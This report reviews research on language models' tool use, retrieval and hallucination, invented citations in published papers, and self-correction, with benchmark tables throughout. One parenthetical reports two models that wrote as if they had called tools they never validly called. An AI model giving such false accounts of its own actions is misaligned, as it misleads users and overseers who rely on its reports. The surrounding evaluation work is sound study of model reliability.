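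A calculator gives an exact but useless answer if the model sends it the wrong calculation. While preparing Toolformer's training data, the model sent 85 / 23 to the calculator for a sentence that described 85 patients as 23% of a group. The calculator correctly returned 3.70, but that number meant nothing in the sentence. Toolformer's filter was designed to discard such calls by checking them against the words that followed, but a deployed model can't run this check because it hasn't written those words yet.

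*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested the first and third decisions with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a made-up value that contradicted what the model might remember, such as an unexpected share price. An answer containing the remembered value would show that the model had ignored the tool. The other 250 tasks were controls that came with the same tools but needed none. Each model first chose whether to call a tool, then received the result and wrote its answer. A rule-based program and two language models classified each response by majority vote.

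| Model | Used the tool correctly | Made no call | Ignored the result | Invented extra data | Called a tool on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

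Grok-4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did best of the 19 models. Its main failure was not calling a tool at all, and once it had called one, it misused the result only about 2% of the time. (Two further models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls but sometimes wrote as if they had, a kind of false report that belongs with models' accounts of themselves.)

Meta's two Llama models called tools almost indiscriminately. The larger one ignored tool results much less often than the smaller one, but it still called a tool on 77.73% of the tasks that needed none. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, called none on those tasks. Both received the same instructions and tools, so the difference must come from the models. Soni attributes it to model family and training.

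Models ignored tool results most often in finance, where the median rate was 12.24%, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices and market values compete with what the tool returns. The benchmark does not test whether models reject wrong results, because its tools are always right by design. A model that accepted every result would score perfectly, but outside the test, tools can return errors and search results can be false.

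### When more tools meant fewer solved tasks

A calculator returns one exact answer, but other tools return leads that a model may not be able to use. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, gives an example from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. GPT-5.3 Codex had to write programs and proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts or rejects each proof.

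In the simplest setup, the model wrote a solution, received the checker's error messages and could make up to five repairs. It solved 12 of 26 tasks. Tan then gave the same model direct access to extra tools for searching for relevant theorems, inspecting an unfinished proof and testing a candidate step, and it solved only 6.

According to Tan, the tools gave the model more possible actions at each step, and so more ways to waste effort on fruitless searches. The logs are consistent with this explanation. With the tools, checker and tool calls rose from 109 to 261, while model calls fell from 159 to 56. The tools worked better inside a scaffold that broke each proof into smaller goals, offered the tools while the model worked on those goals, and decided when to repair or abandon an attempt. This scaffold solved 17 tasks. A version that replaced the tools with a component for reviewing failed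 proofs solved 18, at about seven times the cost of the simplest setup.

The size of the drop is uncertain because six tasks is a small difference and the 26 tasks were ones that an earlier run had failed to solve. On a broader set of 187 tasks, direct access to tools lowered the number solved only from 117 to 109. On 30 harder tasks from a cryptography library, direct access raised the number from 3 to 5, while the controlled scaffold, with both the tools and the reviewing component, solved 2. Tan proposes training models on records of successful and failed tool use so that they learn when calling a tool is useful, much as Toolformer learned to use its calculator.

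## Hallucination before and after retrieval

Search can give a model facts that its weights lack, but unlike a calculator, it can also return outdated, false or irrelevant material. Since 2022, search has made wrong answers to short factual questions much rarer. It has helped less with longer answers, where the model has to report many sources accurately.

### Four ways to get a fact wrong

Suppose a user asks who runs a certain company and how long that person has been in charge. If the model names someone who ran the company when training ended but has since left, its knowledge is outdated, but the training data did support the answer. If it has the right person and start date but subtracts the years wrongly, its reasoning is faulty. If it searches, receives a page about a company with a similar name, and reports that page accurately, retrieval failed. The model hallucinates when it confidently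 gives a name that neither its training nor its context supports.

All of these errors give the user a wrong answer, but search helps with only some of them. It can replace outdated knowledge and supply a fact that the model would otherwise have invented. It doesn't help with the subtraction, and it introduces the possibility of failed retrieval.

Models that cite sources can also hallucinate about them. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the model identifies it wrongly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates wholly invented papers from real papers cited with the wrong authors, title, year or other details. In a content-grounding failure, the source is real but does not say what the model attributes to it. In an example from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a test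 of short factual questions, but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper in fact requires answers that do not change over time. A program can catch most reference failures by looking up the title, but someone has to read the source to catch a content-grounding failure.

### Where errors enter a search

Search can fail at several steps. The model may answer from memory instead of searching, and that answer may be outdated or invented. If it does search, its query may leave out a name or date that the search engine needs. The engine often picks pages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, but a page whose numbers are close to the query's can resemble the question without answering it. The software that extracts text from the pages may miss a table or fail to open a PDF. When the model writes its answer from the extracted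 text, it may misread a passage or use what it remembers instead. It may also cite the wrong page for a claim.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) describe an answer that combined several of these errors. They asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real case. Magesh and colleagues think the search matched it because the short court order uses "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was called William Luther. The model then credited the opinion to Wilgarten, although the next sentence of its answer implied that a Judge Ellis had written it. The real author was Judge Brinkema. Checking that the case existed would not have caught these errors.

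Most errors seem to arise before the model starts to write. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested four models with built-in search, most recently in August 2026. Two annotators sorted samples of the wrong answers the models gave after searching. For every model, poor queries and poor sources caused more than 80% of these errors. In the rest, the model had found good evidence but failed to use it correctly.

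### Short factual questions

Each SimpleQA question has one short, undisputed answer. According to the web page *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and GPT-5 answered 46.0%, apparently without search. Fan and colleagues report about 90% for a version of GPT-4o built for search, and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. About 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong, so 95.1% is close to the maximum score. The older GPT-4o with search beat GPT-5 without it by more than 40 points, which is strong evidence that the gain came mainly from search.

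Another pair of figures for GPT-5, hallucination rates of 9.6% with browsing and 47% without, comes from two different tests in OpenAI's system card. The 9.6% is the share of factual claims that were wrong in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, with browsing on. The 47% is the share of SimpleQA questions that the model got wrong with browsing off. SimpleQA deliberately uses questions that models tended to fail, so the gap reflects harder questions as well as the lack of search, although people often quote it as a measure of the effect of search.

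Kale compared the same models on the same 783 questions with and without search. All the answers predated the models' training cut-offs. A second set of 288 questions covered facts that had changed since the cut-offs, such as who currently holds a post. The models could search at most twice per question. For the changed facts, Kale also tried a fixed procedure that always ran a Google search, had the model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, and put the summary in the prompt.

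| Correct answers | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Changed facts, built-in search | Changed facts, fixed Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

On the older facts, search removed 51% to 68% of each model's errors but introduced a few new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the 783 questions. Search corrected 295 of its wrong answers and made 33 of its right answers wrong, while 143 answers stayed wrong.

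News is a harder test because the model cannot have learned the answer in training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a model wrote questions from that day's BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, 2,100 in total. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. The models also tested without search scored only 51% to 61% in that condition.

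These scores are inflated because every question offered five possible answers. On a later day's questions, the best systems lost 11–13% when they had to answer without options, and the six systems lost 16–17% on average. The BBC is also easy for search engines to find, so less prominent outlets would probably produce lower scores.

Over 70% of the chatbots' errors came from retrieving the wrong source or no relevant content, and they usually answered correctly once they had the right article. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in the question, models that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted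 the false detail 64% of the time.

Agents can search in more than one language and still answer incorrectly. *CocoonBench* (2026) tested agents on questions whose evidence was spread across several languages. In 65.7% of the errors it could classify, the agent had not searched all the languages it needed. Agents rarely stayed in one language, but the most common error, at 37.8%, was to stop after searching only some of the other necessary languages.

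### Real sources that do not support the claim

Short facts are often quick to check, but lawyers need arguments backed by legal authorities. Companies began selling them AI research tools in 2023, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested this and similar claims with 202 questions in the first half of 2024. The questions covered legal doctrine, differences between courts, recent changes in the law, and simple facts about cases, and some contained false premises.

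"Hallucination-Free?", a study of AI legal research tools, counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. This is broader than this report's definition because it includes outdated law and failed retrieval. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without search. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers both correct and properly supported. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research met that standard on 42% of questions and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less than Westlaw's tool but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions.

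LexisNexis's promise held only in the narrow sense that its links generally led to real documents. In one trial, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real later case that discussed *Casey* and that no court had overturned. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the source and know its standing to notice them.

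### HalluHard

By 2026 models were much better, but finding a source still didn't ensure that they reported it accurately. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions as the user, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

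For law, research and medicine, a language model extracts claims and their cited sources from the answers. The checking software runs up to five rounds of web search for each claim, stopping early if it has enough evidence. It opens the most promising pages, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. GPT-5-mini checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of verifiable claims. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions per field and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field.

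Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the software evaluates each answer as a whole. It checks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist, such as a package called "pandas-pro" in an install command.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. The judge is therefore reliable about whether a source exists but less reliable about content, so small differences between models mean little.

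| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by 29%. The rates without search are high partly because the instructions required citations even when models had to recall them from memory.

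Search did not help every model in every field. GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search, while Opus 4.5's fell by almost 12 points. In programming, Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, while GPT-5.2-thinking's fell by half. Both increases are small enough to be chance, so they are best read as showing no measurable benefit from search. Many of the legal questions came from Magesh and colleagues' set, and their explanation may still apply. A passage can match the wording of a legal question but come from the wrong court or year.

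For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted the two kinds of failure separately. A single claim can fail both checks.

| Research questions | Without search | With search | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, reference failures | 38.6% | 7.0% | 82% |
| Opus 4.5, content-grounding failures | 83.9% | 29.5% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures | 28.1% | 6.4% | 77% |
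| GPT-5.2-thinking, content-grounding failures | 73.8% | 51.6% | 30% |

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5 cited about equally few wrong references, but GPT-5.2-thinking still attributed unsupported content to its sources in about half its claims. The scaffolding caused part of this remaining failure, because the models could not open PDFs from the links that the search returned, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may therefore have had only an abstract or a snippet to answer a detailed question. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages. Opus 4.5's lower rate of unsupported content may therefore reflect sources that were easier to open, as well as more careful reading.

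Training also reduced hallucination. Without search, the average rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Written reasoning helped too, but increasing the effort did not always lower the rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Greater effort produced longer answers with more sources, which gave the model more opportunities for error.

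Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the conversation, because the model's earlier answers were part of its input. As conversations continued, hallucination rates rose in the fields that required citations but fell in programming, where the questions tended to become narrower.

Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models more often declined to answer about the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. This may be because the training data contains enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess but too little to make the guess accurate. Search should help most with such items, provided it can reach the full text.

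Newer models score better on some measures of hallucination, but the figures are hard to compare with HalluHard's. OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same launch page, OpenAI says Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. That roughly matches the ratio of the two figures, so the benchmark may measure false claims about the model itself rather than about the world. Fortune (2026) reported that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticized Astra's system card for not always properly explaining how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

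A model can give an inaccurate answer even when it has the right document. The "grounding" test in Google's FACTS benchmark gives the model a document to answer from, so a failed search cannot explain its errors. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on this test, GPT-5 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. All three did better on the benchmark's search questions, at 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2% respectively. The two tests use different questions, so the scores do not show that searching is easier than reading.

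### Deep-research reports

Deep-research systems write long reports with citations, usually by dividing the work among several agents. A searcher summarizes the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Each agent may see only what the previous one wrote, so a claim can change or lose its citation between agents.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three leading open-source systems by comparing sentences from each agent with the input that agent had received. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the input did not fully support it. A supported sentence could still fail if the agent relied on material that had no citation, gave no citation of its own, or left out some of the citations it needed. An automated judge made these decisions and matched human verdicts on 76% of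 a sample of 50 sentences.

Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sentences. The rate was much higher when an agent combined documents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 62.0% of sentences contained mistakes in summaries of all the results for a query. AI-Q's researcher, which ran on a small model, made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, which ran on a much stronger one. Yet the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, because many of the researcher's faulty notes never reached those reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations.

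In response to these findings, Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and replaced the researcher's notes with original extracts from the sources. These scaffolding changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points without making the reports worse in other respects. The gain was modest, given that the changes targeted the stage where most of the errors arose.

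### Searching to confirm a guess

A model can guess an answer from memory and use search to confirm it, instead of following the evidence to an answer as a good researcher would. This works only if the guess is right. OpenAI designed the BrowseComp test to measure persistent searching for facts that are hard to find, and it reports a score of 91.5% for Astra. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) presents evidence that part of earlier models' BrowseComp scores came from memory.

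Without any tools, and with four attempts at each question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly. The average for six models was 26.1%. When the models could search a fixed library from which every document supporting the correct answer had been deleted, the average fell to 6.2%, and every model did worse than it had without search.

According to *LiveBrowseComp*, this drop occurred because the agents needed search to confirm their guesses and struggled to proceed when it could not. But a careful agent should doubt a guess it finds no support for, and the library still contained misleading documents that resembled the right ones. The drop shows that unhelpful results can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer it remembered, but it does not prove that the agents were wrong to reconsider.

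The models' search records are more direct evidence. In more than half of all queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page it had retrieved, and this share grew as the search went on. When a search did return a document that supported the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

That last result seems to conflict with Kale and with Suzgun and colleagues, who found that models usually answered correctly once they had the right source. The results probably differ because their questions mostly required one fact from one page, so a good page made the answer obvious. A BrowseComp question combines several clues, and a useful document may settle only one of them.

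A set of 335 new questions depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, to keep models from answering from memory. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 28.0%, compared with 60.4%. Human searchers found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. Much of the gap between each model's two scores therefore probably came from what it already knew.

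Search is also less useful when the results disagree. *SealQA* (2025), by Thinh Pham and colleagues, consists of questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On its hardest set, o3 and o4-mini with tools answered only 17.1% and 6.3% of questions correctly, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Pham and colleagues chose questions that several models had repeatedly failed, so these figures describe an extreme case, and both models are now old. But *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) tested five newer models with built-in search, and for 244 of its 423 questions, none of the five gave a correct answer.

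### Having search and using it

A product with a good search tool can still answer from memory. Amani and colleagues also gave their 1,000 prompts to three other companies' models. GPT-5.3-chat had searched on only 140 of them, while DeepSeek-v4-flash searched on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. They then disabled search and reran each model on the prompts for which it had chosen to search, and a language model rated both sets of answers.

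Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 on a five-point scale, and Grok-4.3's from 3.30 to 3.81. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most often, but its average fell from 3.41 to 3.29. These ratings are rough, since the judge came within one point of human ratings in only 67–77% of cases. All four models scored higher on the prompts they answered without searching than on those where they searched, so they seem fairly good at skipping search when memory is enough.

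It is harder for a model to recognise when its own knowledge is not enough. In Kale's test of changed facts, every question required a search, and many contained words such as "current". GPT-5 still skipped the search on about 8% of the questions and got all of those wrong. Skipped searches accounted for more than a quarter of GPT-5's errors and about 40% of those made by GPT-5-mini, which skipped the search on 12.5% of the questions.

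Kale's fixed Google procedure always searched instead of letting the model decide whether to, and all four models did much better with it. GPT-5 rose from 71.4% to 90.9% with the same weights. The procedure also used a different search engine and gave the model the results in a different way, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Still, GPT-5 could answer most of these questions when the software always fetched suitable material.

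### Why invented citations still spread

Invented references have become more common in published work, even though search removes about four-fifths of reference failures. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central.

Zhao and colleagues first looked for each cited title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then set aside references to non-academic material and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Some references had failed such checks even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure publications, so the team used the unmatched rate from that period as a baseline and treated only the later increase as hallucination.

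By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central were hallucinated. If the trend continued to December, these collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The method estimates a total and cannot prove that a language model invented any particular reference. But rates were higher in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the view that language models were the source.

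Another large audit found much lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Maxim Topaz and colleagues found a made-up reference in one of every 458 biomedical papers from 2025 and one of every 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central works out to roughly one invented reference for every seven papers, since papers in their sample had about 51 references each. The methods explain at least part of this gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and counted a mismatch only after confirming it. Many invented references may have neither number. Both audits still found a steep rise from the middle of 2024.

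Invented references have also become more common in conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) studied computational linguistics conferences and found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 such references in the 2025 proceedings of a leading computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

This rise could have happened despite better search for several reasons. Some authors use a model without search, or one that has search but writes the reference list from memory. The audits cover only finished papers, so they cannot show how often this happens. Models that do search still get some references wrong, and a longer list is more likely to contain an error. If a tool invented 2% of references, a list of 50 would have a 64% chance of containing at least one invented reference (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). More people also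 use these tools now, so the total number of errors can grow even as each tool improves. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search may have contributed to the rise. The steepest increase began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, around the time that AI research assistants started to produce citations automatically.

Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of references were invented, which fits occasional carelessness better than wholesale fabrication. These papers tended to come from small teams whose members had published little before. A false reference among dozens of real ones is easy to miss, especially for someone who does not know the field well.

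Peer reviewers also miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 of them from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, each of which had been read by three to five reviewers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which does not systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Automatic citation checkers could catch many of these, but the ones Badalova and Mayr tested also flagged many genuine references.

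Once published, fabricated references can mislead careful authors. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, warns that a researcher may cite a paper that looks legitimate but is later retracted because its references were fabricated. Other authors may copy an invented reference into their own papers. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear in its index only as citations, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Their audit counted a title as real if Google Scholar listed several papers citing it, so it would have missed an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

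## Checking answers after they are written

Software can check the citations in a finished answer, along with many other things. If an answer fails, the software can return it to the model for revision or have the model write a new one. How much this helps depends on what the check compares the answer with and how often the check is wrong.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose a model drafts a legal memo that adds up a client's losses, quotes a court decision, and argues that the decision applies to the client.

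An exact check uses a fixed rule to determine whether something is correct. A program can redo the memo's sum, run code against tests, or verify each step of a formal proof. But the program applies only that rule, so it would accept a correct sum of the wrong losses.

An evidence-based check looks up each claim in a source outside the model. It can reveal that a cited court decision does not exist or does not contain the quoted words. It fails when the search misses the source or the source is wrong.

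A second model can read the memo and judge whether the argument holds, which a rule or a database cannot do. But its judgement may be wrong, and it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

A model can catch slips by rereading its own memo. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that a model's own feedback cannot identify knowledge the model lacks.

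Exact checks, evidence-based checks and second models all count as external verifiers, and real systems often combine them. HalluHard's judge, for example, uses both search and a second model.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly on each of eight independent attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. A perfect verifier would recognise any correct answer, so the system would succeed about 98.3% of the time.

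Now suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 attempts, 40 are right and the checker accepts 36 of them. It also accepts 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Only 36 of the 48 accepted answers, or 75%, are right. *Scaffolding is all you need* (2026), a blog post on the reliability of such systems, gives the general formula:

share of accepted answers that are right = αp / (αp + β(1 − p))

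Here *p* is the share of all answers that are right, α is the share of right answers the checker accepts, and β is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Checking improves on the unchecked answers only if α is greater than β.

More attempts do not overcome the checker's errors. With eight attempts, this checker has a 99.5% chance of accepting at least one answer, but the first answer it accepts still has only a 75% chance of being right. Accepted answers are also less reliable on harder problems. If the model is right only 5% of the time, 19% of the accepted answers are right.

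The 98.3% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. If a model always solves the same 40% of problems and always fails on the rest, eight attempts will still solve only 40%. Real models fall between these two cases. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 100 problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about planning moves to restack blocks. GPT-4 solved 40% on the first attempt. With a perfect checker, it solved 68% within 15 attempts and 72% within 25, although 15 independent attempts would have solved nearly all of them.

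Qwen3-14B, a newer model, showed the same shortfall on Blocksworld problems that change partway through (Salas, 2026, *Governance Records as Supervision*). With written reasoning, it solved 30 of 80 problems in one attempt each. On a separate set of 32, it solved 24 within eight attempts, while eight independent attempts at the first set's success rate would have solved about 31.

### Asking a model to correct itself

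Several papers from 2023 reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. They repeated the procedure, having the model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again with the review in its context. They did this with and without using the answer key to decide when to stop.

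| Correct answers | First answer | Review, stopping when right | One review, no answer key | Two reviews, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so the first drop on GSM8K is only eight questions. But accuracy also fell for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and with other wordings of the review prompt. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. The answer key had prevented right answers from being replaced. On multiple-choice tests such as CommonSenseQA, the answer key also helps because a model that learns its choice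 was wrong can find the right one by elimination.

Two other apparent successes weakened under a fairer comparison. In one writing task, the review prompt contained useful instructions that the original prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers over two rounds, producing nine responses. The debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

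Stechly and colleagues compared self-criticism with exact checking on problems where a program can recognise any valid solution. They used Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with disguised vocabulary, the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24) and graph colouring (colouring points so that no two connected points match). GPT-4 proposed a solution, and either GPT-4 or the program criticised it, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, GPT-4 got no criticism and kept starting over until the program accepted an answer.

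| Problems solved (of 100) | One attempt | GPT-4 criticises itself | Program names the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 accepted only 4.2% of correct colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones. Because α was smaller than β, GPT-4's approval made a colouring slightly less likely to be correct. It judged ordinary Blocksworld plans much better, accepting about 85% of valid ones and 19% of invalid ones. Ordinary Blocksworld was also the only puzzle where self-criticism helped.

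Much of the exact checker's benefit came from recognising a correct answer when one appeared. In graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, fresh attempts did about as well as attempts guided by criticism. In ordinary Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 solved 60 problems when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87 when it reported the first error.

### Whether reasoning training changed this

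GPT-4 and the other models in these experiments predate the training that taught models to reason at length. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and go over the problem again. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what this rechecking achieves in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each possible answer in the reasoning, so the researchers could compare every answer with the one before it.

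When the models reviewed their answers, they left them unchanged more than 90% of the time, and most models corrected a wrong answer in fewer than 2% of reviews. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reviewed their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Reviews were more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on worked solutions that stopped after either the first or the sixth possible answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longer solutions raised final accuracy by about four points, almost entirely because the models' first answers improved. If a model corrects a slip before reaching any answer, this method counts the correction as part of the first answer, so reasoning training may have improved self-correction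 more than these figures show.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that models sometimes fail to correct errors they can recognise. Tsui planted the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of this gap, and training on 5,306 examples of corrections closed 76.0%.

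Tsui traces the gap to post-training data. The typical example in ordinary datasets contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170 of them. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models without reasoning training also recover from some planted errors, so reinforcement learning may strengthen a behavior they already have. But planted errors are easier to correct than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to correct many of the rest.

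Exact checkers can also help during training. Qwen3-14B solved 30 of Salas's 80 planning problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 1 when it did not. Salas then trained the model on 24 plans that it had written with reasoning and that an exact checker had approved. The trained model solved 57 problems without written reasoning, and eight repetitions of the training gave between 45 and 70. But in another comparison, also repeated eight times, training on plans chosen by the checker did not reliably produce a better model than training on plans the model had chosen itself. The exact checker was still needed to tell which new plans were valid.

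### Agreement as a sign of truth

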